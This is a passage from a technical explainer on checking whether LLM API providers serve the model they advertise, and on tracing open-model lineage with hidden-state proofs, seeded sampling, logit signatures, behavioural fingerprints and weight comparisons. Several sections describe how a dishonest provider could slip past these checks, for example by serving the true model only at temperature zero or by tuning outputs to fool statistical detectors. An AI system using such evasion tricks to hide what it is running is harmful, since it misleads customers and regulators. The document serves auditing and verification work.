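*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method developed at the company Prime Intellect, sends the largest entries of the hidden state instead of a random projection. Large entries are less sensitive to rounding. A bf16 number has a sign, an exponent (a power of two) and a mantissa (the remaining digits). When the researchers recomputed hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, the exponents matched exactly for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest entries but for only 91.5 percent of all 4,096 entries.

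The provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest entries once every 32 tokens. Storing each position and value would take 6 bytes per entry, so TOPLOC instead stores a curve that passes through all 128 points. For example, if position 3 has the value 5 and position 7 has the value 13, both points are on the line $y = 2x - 1$, and the provider can send only the numbers 2 and −1. A verifier whose own largest entries are at positions 3 and 7 recovers 5 and 13 from the line. For 128 points, the curve is a polynomial with 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each. The actual calculation uses remainders after division, which avoids rounding errors. The proof takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth the size of the full hidden states.

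The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much. Across different chips and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden system prompt, even a short one telling the model to praise tacos, produced at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC classified every case correctly, although the researchers chose the thresholds after analysing some of the same results. That probably matters little for changes of this size, because the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

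Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs, and they expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be much more difficult to detect. Karvonen and colleagues replaced TOPLOC's fixed thresholds with a trained classifier. This version was good at detecting 4-bit weights too, but it needed more data than Activation-DiFR. To detect an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 for Llama 3.1 8B, it needed 0.63 bytes per token, while Activation-DiFR needed 0.31. When the provider ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100 chips and the verifier used H200s, the modified TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

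### Token-DiFR

The other method from Karvonen and colleagues, Token-DiFR, needs only the text and a known random seed from the provider. Most modern inference software chooses a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed can generate the same random numbers.

Suppose a model gives "cat" a score of 2.0 and "dog" 1.5, and the random numbers added to them are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model should pick "dog". The gap is 0 if the provider's text contains "dog" and 0.3 if it contains "cat". Rounding can change the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, so honest runs should produce few nonzero gaps, most of them small. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

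| Run | Llama 3.1 8B, matching tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, average gap | Qwen3-30B-A3B, matching tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set-up | 99% | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Honest, A100 chip | 99% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.02 |
| Honest, Hugging Face software | 99% | 0.00 | 95% | 0.06 |
| 8-bit cache | 97% | 0.01 | 96% | 0.02 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.04 | 93% | 0.05 |

For Llama, every honest run is closer to the reference than either faulty run. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Hugging Face run used the right weights at the right precision, but its average gap was larger than the 4-bit model's. Karvonen and colleagues left this run out of their main results for Qwen, arguing that a difference this large should not count as noise. That is reasonable, but it makes the threshold depend partly on which software the verifier accepts. A provider serving the right model with other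 software could fail the check.

Token-DiFR needs much more text than Activation-DiFR because most tokens match even when the model is quantised, and a matching token gives no direct evidence of a fault. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 tokens gave an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights, but the strict figure didn't reach 1.000 until 1,000 tokens. Detecting the 8-bit cache as reliably took 10,000 tokens.

Few providers let customers set a random seed that a verifier can reproduce. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to audit five providers of Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores fell between those of the 16-bit reference and a copy with an 8-bit cache, consistent with its advertised precision. SiliconFlow's scores matched those of an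 8-bit model, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

A dishonest provider could pass this audit by serving the right model only when a customer sets the temperature to zero. Checking ordinary traffic requires the provider to cooperate on sampling seeds.

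### Whether the model wrote the text

Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC show that the hidden states a provider sends are consistent with the text and the released model, but not that the released model wrote the text. A provider could have a small model write the answer, run the released model over the finished text, and send the hidden states from that run, which would match the verifier's. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this.

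A provider with a small enough writing model could save money by cheating this way, although it would have to keep the large model in memory. Karvonen and colleagues argue that it would save little because it would still have to run the correct model. But they also explain that verification takes little compute because reading a finished text is several times faster than generating it, and the same is true for the provider.

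Honest mistakes can also go undetected. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. If a bug affects only the choice of tokens, the hidden states are still correct for the resulting text. Token-DiFR can detect both problems because the seed determines nearly every token in advance. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it together with Activation-DiFR when the stakes are high.

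A refusal direction computed by the provider would be weaker evidence than either. The provider could compute it once on the released weights and then serve a different model, because nothing connects the direction to the answers customers receive. Activation-DiFR at least forces the provider to run the right model on each answer that might be checked.

All of these recomputation methods require the verifier to have the model's weights. Customers can use them on open models, but only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can use them on closed models.

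### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof could show that particular weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights. The provider would first publish a commitment, a short value that ties the provider to those weights, and then attach a proof to every answer. Xu and Sheng suggest proving only that a fingerprint came from the right weights, but the provider could do that and still answer customers with a different model.

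Computing time is the main obstacle. For one pass through Llama-2-13B, zkLLM takes 986 seconds for one stage and 803 for another. Ong and colleagues say the first stage generates a proof and the second checks it, whereas Karvonen and colleagues say the first makes a commitment and the second generates the proof. If each token of a 2,000-token answer needed its own pass, the first stage would take about 23 days and the second more than 18. If the first stage only commits to the weights, the provider could do it once and avoid most of the 23 days, but the second stage would still take too long to be practical. Another system takes about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. By contrast, TOPLOC takes 0.26 milliseconds per token to produce its proofs for the 13-billion-parameter model.

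Most of these systems also require engineers to rewrite the model in a restricted form of arithmetic. According to Ong and colleagues, this reduces the model's quality and rules out fast inference software such as vLLM. In return, a valid proof gives mathematical certainty about the calculation it covers, without needing a threshold or an allowance for noise.

Secure hardware would make it possible to hash the model that is actually running. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If this program hashes the weights and handles the customer's encrypted connection itself, the customer can confirm that the answers come from the published weights.

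This would distinguish the released weights from even the lightest fine-tune, which none of the statistical tests can guarantee. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer and whoever inspected the program. The provider also has physical access to the machine, which gives it more opportunity to attack than a remote intruder has. A matching hash of the weights would not reveal a hidden system prompt or a sampling bug unless the signed digest also covered those parts of the service.

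### What probabilities reveal

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of possible next tokens, which reveal more than text but less than hidden states. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, show that these numbers can identify the model that produced them. The last normalisation step in a typical language model gives every hidden state the same length, which places it on a sphere. The final layer then stretches and rotates the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the layer's weights.

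In two dimensions, the hidden state (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) after rescaling to length 1. If the final layer doubles the first entry, the output is (1.2, 0.8). Every output $(x, y)$ of this model satisfies $(x/2)^2 + y^2 = 1$, and for this output the sum is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A model that tripled the second entry instead would output (0.6, 2.4), which gives a sum of 5.85.

Finlayson and colleagues compared several open models and found that each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to the others'. The test could even distinguish between the last two saved versions of Olmo 2 from the same training run. The verifier needs the output of only one generation step, and doesn't need the prompt or the rest of the weights.

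To produce convincing fake outputs for a closed model, a forger would have to work out its ellipse from the API. For a hidden size $d$, the number of queries needed grows slightly faster than $d^3$, and the computing time grows as $d^6$. With $d = 4{,}096$, $d^3$ is about 69 billion and $d^6$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. This difficulty doesn't protect an open model, because anyone can read the ellipse from the published weights.

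The ellipse depends only on the final normalisation and output layer. A provider who quantised or fine-tuned all the earlier layers but left those two parts unchanged would produce outputs on the same ellipse. The signature can therefore expose a substitute with a different final layer, but a match doesn't show that the rest of the model is unchanged.

### Tests that use only the answers

A customer with black-box access can still ask the same questions many times and compare the range of answers with a trusted copy's. In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed model equality testing, which treats this as a statistical problem: do two sets of answers come from the same distribution? As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the test uses a similarity function $k$ that counts how many characters or tokens two answers have in common at the same positions. It then computes

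$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted model and $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the API. If the distributions are the same, the result is 0. For a simple case, let $k$ be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the trusted model says "yes" 80 percent of the time and the API 60 percent. The result is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

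*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to monitor an API over time. The system sends 800 short requests, keeps the first token of each answer, and compares the results with an earlier set. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, it pools the two sets, splits them randomly in half many times, and counts how often the halves differ as much as the original sets did. In controlled tests, it immediately detected a new model family, a new version, different inference software and 8-bit quantisation. It took 18 rounds to detect a small temperature change.

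Leshin and colleagues also monitored Kimi K2 0905 and found that, in November 2025, DeepInfra's version changed detectably in nearly every round, while Moonshot's own never did. Yet DeepInfra passed Moonshot's trigger test that month and had perfect format accuracy, so unstable answers don't necessarily mean poor tool calls. In December, the system detected a change at another provider, Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, an explanation that involves no change to the weights.

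Even one-word answers can help identify a model. A July 2026 study asked 165 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter simple questions, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", in four languages. Truly random choices would have 6.6 bits of uncertainty per answer, but the models' answers typically had about 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. The answers a model gives most often form its fingerprint. One service sold as a company's own flagship model had a fingerprint indistinguishable from that of an open Qwen model.

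*How to Verify an LLM API Is Real* gives typical distances between these fingerprints, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common:

| Comparison | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| A model with itself | 0.14 |
| The same model at two providers | 0.23 |
| Two different models | 0.46 |

When the threshold is set so that the two error rates are equal, each is 7.3 percent with 40 sets of questions and 10.6 percent with eight. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services are running the wrong model. At 7.3 percent, the test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 services running the right model, so most of the flagged services would be false positives. The test is therefore better suited to choosing which providers to examine more closely than to establishing that a provider is serving the wrong model.

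Some questions are much less useful than others for telling models apart. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found that, when asked to "pick a word", 105 models from more than twenty developers answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. If two services both give that answer, it is very weak evidence that they run the same model.

Output statistics can also be easier to manipulate than hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of quantised models until their text was, on average, as probable under the reference model as that model's own text. A detector based on that average then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. They also report that a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, which compares each answer with 100 from a trusted copy, couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals.

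### Fingerprints that respond to small changes

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, June 2026) takes the opposite approach to robust fingerprinting methods. It is designed for regulators who have audited one version of a model and want to recognise that version in use. The paper defines an instance as the exact weights together with the system prompt and sampling settings.

The researchers first tested LLMmap, an existing method that identifies models from their answers to eight questions and is meant to ignore modifications. When they gave it models that someone had modified to remove refusals, it generally labelled them as the originals. That is the right answer for tracing copied weights, but a regulator who relied on it would apply the original's safety results to a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

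FLIPS asks a model for a random sequence of 500 symbols, each of which must be one of two given words or characters. Language models are bad at this. In most cases, the model gave the two symbols probabilities within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps, so its biases usually determined the sequence. FLIPS converts each sequence to zeros and ones and calculates 57 statistics, 31 of them from a standard test suite for random number generators. A classifier then decides which known instance the statistics resemble most.

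The researchers built 237 instances from 25 open models by varying the temperature, system prompt and quantisation, and by including five models with refusals removed. With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the right instance 77 percent of the time. It identified the models with refusals removed 75 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, it identified 87 percent of 4-bit copies but only 61 percent of 8-bit ones.

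An LLMmap classifier retrained on the same instances reached at most 33 percent. This comparison somewhat favours FLIPS, which had 300 training samples per instance to LLMmap's 40. LLMmap also used at most eight queries, and FLIPS scored 60 percent with eight.

The first version of the paper reported 96 percent accuracy with eight queries, but an error had leaked the correct answers into the test data. When a statistic was missing, the code filled in the average for that instance, which in effect labelled the sample. Without the leak, the original method scored 25 percent. The researchers published a correction and redesigned the classifier, and the 77 percent result comes from the new version.

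That accuracy applies only when the instance is in the regulator's database. A provider who quietly changes a model will usually create an unrecorded instance, so the classifier has to recognise that it is new. When Richardeau and colleagues withheld 10 percent of the instances, FLIPS flagged 41 percent of their samples as new, and only 23 percent of its flags were correct. In 1,000 samples, about 96 would come from unknown instances, and FLIPS would flag about 39 of those, along with more than 130 samples from known instances.

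The AUC for FLIPS rose from 0.69 to 0.85 when the unknown instances differed from every known one in at least two respects. But in the ordinary test, the known instance that FLIPS ranked closest to an unknown one differed from it in just one respect 91 percent of the time. An unrecorded 8-bit copy would therefore often look most like the version the provider had advertised.

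## Tracing where an open model came from

Anyone can download an open model's weights and compare them with another model's. Most such comparisons are made because someone suspects that a supposedly new model was derived from an earlier model's weights. Unlike checks on a running service, much of this work doesn't need the publisher's help.

### Who asks, and what they have to show

- A licensor, a developer who released weights under conditions, has to show that the suspect model contains those weights and that the licence forbade what the publisher did with them. The Llama3-V team acknowledged a violation and withdrew its model after public scrutiny, Xu and colleagues report.
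- A model hub has to find false labels without accusing many honest publishers. Hugging Face hosts over 2 million models, according to Cisco.
- A regulator or security team that knows of a flaw in one model wants to find others that may have inherited it. Descent shows only that the flaw could be there, so they still have to test for it.
- A public funder may want evidence that a team trained its own model. South Korea's science ministry required teams to demonstrate that they had reinitialised the weights and retrained them on their own data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026).

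A fingerprint is least useful to the funder, because low similarity to every known model doesn't show that a team trained its own model. The model might come from an unpublished one, or someone might have disguised its source.

Auditors also need a definition of descent. Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution counts two models as related only if a chain of weight derivation connects them, which can include fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning and merging. Sharing an architecture, a tokeniser or training data isn't enough, so Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B count as independent. The standard also counts distillation, but comparing weights can't detect that link when the student model was trained from random weights, because it contains none of its teacher's weights.

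### Architecture and tokeniser

An audit starts with the model's configuration file, which is the easiest evidence to check. It lists the number of layers, the hidden size and other dimensions, which suggest possible sources and determine which comparisons will work.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool from 2026, compares these files before it loads any weights. Cisco writes that the kit can confidently classify two models with identical specifications as related. This is risky and conflicts with Cisco's own standard, under which similar architecture is not sufficient evidence. For example, OpenLLaMA has the same architecture as Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch. Cisco reports that the kit classified this pair correctly. Still, an auditor should treat matching specifications only as a reason to keep checking.

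The kit also measures how much two models' tokenisers overlap, but leaves the result out of its score. StableLM and Pythia use the same tokeniser but share no weights, so a match doesn't prove that one model came from another. A different tokeniser doesn't prove independence either, because a developer can replace the original.

### Weights, then activations

If the configuration files don't settle the matter, the kit compares five properties of the weights:

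- the positions of the token embeddings relative to one another
- the lengths of those embeddings, which reflect how common each token is
- the normalisation weights
- the way the weights' overall size changes from layer to layer
- the weights themselves, entry by entry, in a sample of matching layers.

It combines them into a score from 0 to 1 and leaves out any it can't compute, for instance when the models have different numbers of layers.

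These properties have different weaknesses. Reordering the hidden state would ruin the entry-by-entry comparison, but it shouldn't affect the relative positions of the embeddings. Cisco includes normalisation weights because fine-tuning barely changes them, but they can look alike in unrelated models, as the Solar Open dispute showed.

Activations come next because they take longer to collect and can separate models less clearly. Wang and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with four derivatives and two unrelated models:

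| Method | What it reads | Derivatives | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | hidden states | 0.85–0.89 | 0.75 and 0.83 |
| PCS | weights | 0.90–1.00 | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| GhostSpec, general trend | weights | 0.99–1.00 | 0.27 and 0.43 |

REEF's lowest-scoring derivative was only 0.02 above its highest-scoring unrelated model. Comparing activations is still worthwhile when the weights have incompatible shapes or comparing them gives an unclear result. Comparing refusal directions can also help if the models' hidden sizes match, but only a high cosine is very informative.

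The probe set should be private, because a publisher who knows the prompts can train the model to score low on them. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they haven't tested their fingerprint against this kind of attack, such as fine-tuning designed to rotate the refusal direction. The auditor can publish a hash of the prompts beforehand to show that nobody chose them to get a particular result.

### Controls

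The auditor should run the same comparisons on control models, including derivatives that have changed about as much as the suspect may have and unrelated models with the same architecture and hidden size.

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are useful controls because public documentation shows which started from Qwen weights, which from Llama weights and which from NVIDIA's own. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used Cisco's kit to find each Nemotron model's 15 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 184 models, 12 percent of which were Qwen models.

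| Starting weights | Nemotron models | Average share of Qwen models among the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 11.9% |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% |

The order matches the documentation. The share for models built on Qwen may be as low as 20.9 percent because many of their nearest neighbours are other Nemotron models built on Qwen, which count as NVIDIA's. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a detection signal, not proof that one particular model descends from another.

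### Training records

Cosine similarity is the same whichever model comes first, so an auditor can't use it to tell which model was copied from the other, but can use release dates, training logs and saved checkpoints. The auditor could also test these records by rerunning a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. This step comes last because it needs the publisher's cooperation.

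Cisco's standard accepts three kinds of evidence of descent:

- official documentation that names the parent model and the method
- checks on the weights, such as matching hashes or a layer-by-layer comparison
- third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited.

Wide citation is a poor test of accuracy, since a mistaken accusation can also attract a lot of attention. The standard treats models as independent if the evidence is ambiguous. Cisco argues that a false match immediately leads to a licensing accusation or a security alert, while later reviews can catch a missed match. That makes sense for accusations, but a security team looking for an inherited flaw might reasonably investigate every ambiguous case.

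### How often Cisco's kit is wrong

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated model pairs, with a threshold of 0.70. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), the kit classified 96.4 percent of pairs correctly and found 94.6 percent of the related pairs (its recall), and 98.1 percent of the matches it reported were correct (its precision). These figures imply that it missed three related pairs and reported one false match.

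Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer model half as wide or rebuilding the vocabulary. Such changes could explain the misses, but it is less clear how they would explain a match between unrelated models.

One false match in 56 is a rate of 1.8 percent. If the pairs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The rate matters most in the kit's scan mode, which compares one model with a database of about 150. At 1.8 percent per comparison, an unrelated model would get nearly three false matches on average. The real number may be lower, because Cisco chose difficult pairs and the scan adjusts its score using the configuration files.

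### One derivative among 100 suspects

A test's precision depends on how many of the suspects really are derivatives. Let $\pi$ be that share, $t$ the share of derivatives that the test finds, and $f$ the share of unrelated models that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged model is a derivative is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose a hub has 100 suspect models and only one is a derivative. A test that finds every derivative but flags 71 percent of unrelated models, as AttnDiff did at a threshold of 0.5, would give one correct match and about 70 false alarms, so about 1.4 percent of the flagged models would be derivatives.

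Stricter tests do much better. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes one that needs only the suspect's answers. It uses multiple-choice questions to which the source model consistently gives a wrong answer that few unrelated models give, and counts how often the suspect gives the same wrong answer. On 40 such questions, the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the base model's answer 39 times, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so 10 times. Across 770 pairs of models, the test identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unrelated ones. The test assumes that the suspect's provider isn't trying to evade it.

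| Test | Derivatives found | Unrelated models flagged | False alarms among 99 | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnDiff at 0.5 | 100% | 71% | 71 | 1.4% |
| Cisco's kit | 94.5% | 1.8% | 1.8 | 35% |
| Stemma | 87.8% | 1% | 1.0 | 47% |
| Hypothetical stricter test | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 91% |

About half the pairs in the benchmark for Cisco's kit were related, but only one suspect in 100 is related here, so the kit's precision falls from 98 percent to 35 percent. A flag from a broad scan should therefore lead to a closer check, not an accusation. The same score is much stronger evidence when there is already good reason to suspect a model.

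Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, show how to set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Their method plants a mark by training a model to build its conclusions in secret patterns, then looks for those patterns in 100 answers. From unmarked control models, they estimated that at most 2.95 percent of answers would match by chance. A standard bound on sums of independent results, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

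$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\tfrac{100}{2}\ln 1000} = 2.95 + 18.58 \approx 21.5,$$

which they round up to 22. The same calculation would work for any fingerprint that gives a yes or no for each prompt, as long as the results are independent and no unrelated model matches more often than the controls suggest.

### Huawei's Pangu Pro and Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, computed the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four attention matrices, which gave one sequence per matrix type from the first layer to the last. For each type, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the two models' sequences. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927.

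In a comparison of 12 models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, but some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The researchers also looked at known derivatives, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that its developer had converted from an ordinary model. They suspected Huawei of doing the same kind of conversion. They describe the Qwen model's curves as strongly similar to those of its source.

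The metric is weak evidence of copying because a standard deviation ignores the weights' positions, as do the distributions compared in the Solar Open dispute. The correlation is also high whenever both sequences follow a similar trend. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 5, 9) have a correlation of 0.96 because both rise. Pangu's score was unusual compared with the controls, but 0.927 is not far above the 0.9 that Qwen models can reach with one another. Products of weight matrices, like those in ICS, would have been a better test because they keep much more information about the individual weights.

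The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, according to Zhang (2025). The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but a team can use borrowed code to train new weights.

Huawei's lab denied that it had continued training another company's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives. Neither the correlation nor the denial proves where the weights came from. Training logs and early checkpoints would be much better evidence.

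### Naver's vision encoder and Qwen

The Naver dispute had a clear outcome because the company acknowledged using Qwen's encoder. Newsspace (2026) reported a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent, but the news reports of this similarity mention no comparison with an unrelated encoder.

The cosine of 0.9951 is slightly too low for an exact copy. The ministry said Naver had used the weights unchanged, which should give a cosine of 1. The difference implies a sideways change of about 10 percent, far more than saving the weights in a 16-bit format would cause. The analyst may have compared Naver's encoder with the wrong Qwen release.

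The ministry didn't need the score to establish that Naver had used existing weights for its video and audio encoders. A vice minister said in the briefing printed by Inven Global that Naver's own technical report stated this. He added that using external encoders was common, and that the objection was to leaving their weights frozen.

The harder question was whether this disqualified the whole model. Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve and the language model to a brain. Industry sources put the encoder at about 12 percent of the parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. The ministry told the newspaper that it had set no specific criteria for "from scratch". But Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the ministry had defined an eligible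 model as one that a Korean team developed from design to pre-training. Naver would have advanced on its scores alone, but the ministry eliminated it for failing the independence requirement.

Naver has since built its own vision encoder, which it describes in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026). Lee reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) that the ministry expects to choose the project's two finalists in February 2027.

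### Registries and escrow

Xu and Sheng propose a registry that could make such checks routine. Platforms and model marketplaces would keep the refusal-direction fingerprints of approved base models and their licensed derivatives. If the origin of a service's model were unclear, a regulator or platform operator could demand temporary access to the model, compute its fingerprint and look for a match in the registry. The provider could still hand over one model and serve another, unless a proof tied the fingerprint to the running model.

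A larger registry also produces more false matches. Suppose it stores 1,000 SimHashes and uses the suggested threshold of 0.2. If unrelated fingerprints behave like random directions, a new model would get about 14 false matches with 128-bit hashes. With 512-bit hashes, only about 3 in 1,000 new models would get a false match. Xu and Sheng warn that such hashes don't inherently resist deliberate collisions, so someone might alter a model until its hash matched an approved one.

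In another version, developers would deposit private fingerprints with a trusted third party, which would compare them during a dispute and issue a binding verdict. Neither side would have to reveal its fingerprint to the other. A dated deposit could also help show which model came first. But the third party would have to compute the fingerprints itself, because a developer could otherwise deposit one that didn't come from its model. Xu and Sheng point out that the arrangement creates a single point of failure.

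Nobody has shown that either system works in practice. Xu and Sheng call their hashing, zero-knowledge and third-party schemes "theoretical constructs", and leave a scalable fingerprint database to future work. They say their method mainly suits platforms that already hold the weights and regulators who can require developers to submit models.

### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can make one model resemble another by training it on the other model's answers, without copying any weights. A low cosine between the two models' activation directions doesn't rule out such training.

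Fingerprints based on behaviour may reflect training on another model's outputs. Chang and colleagues also compared the Nemotron models using a fingerprint from the company VAIL, which measures how a model's output scores respond to fixed inputs. Qwen models made up 14.9 percent of VAIL's catalogue but 20.4 percent of the nearest neighbours of Nemotron models with NVIDIA's own weights. Cisco's weight comparison showed no such excess. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference. But the VAIL figure comes from only ten models, and Chang and colleagues say that differences between the catalogues or methods could also be responsible.

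Cisco's standard counts formal distillation as descent but, as Chang and colleagues note, excludes training on synthetic data alone. Neither process requires copying weights, so an auditor should report shared weights and training on another model's outputs separately.

### What a match means for a licence claim

A match can show that a publisher used someone else's weights, but not that the publisher lacked the right to use them. As Wang and colleagues note, most developers who build on open models comply with the licences. Whether a particular use is a breach is a legal question that depends on the licence terms for that version of the model, any separate permission, and whether the publisher met conditions such as giving credit or avoiding commercial use.

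Conversely, a publisher can honour a licence and still falsely claim to have trained a model from scratch. The Korean project also required that entries raise no licensing issues with third-party models. The Asia Business Daily reported concerns that Naver's model would fail this condition if Alibaba later changed Qwen's licence. Such a change would not affect the similarity between the encoders.
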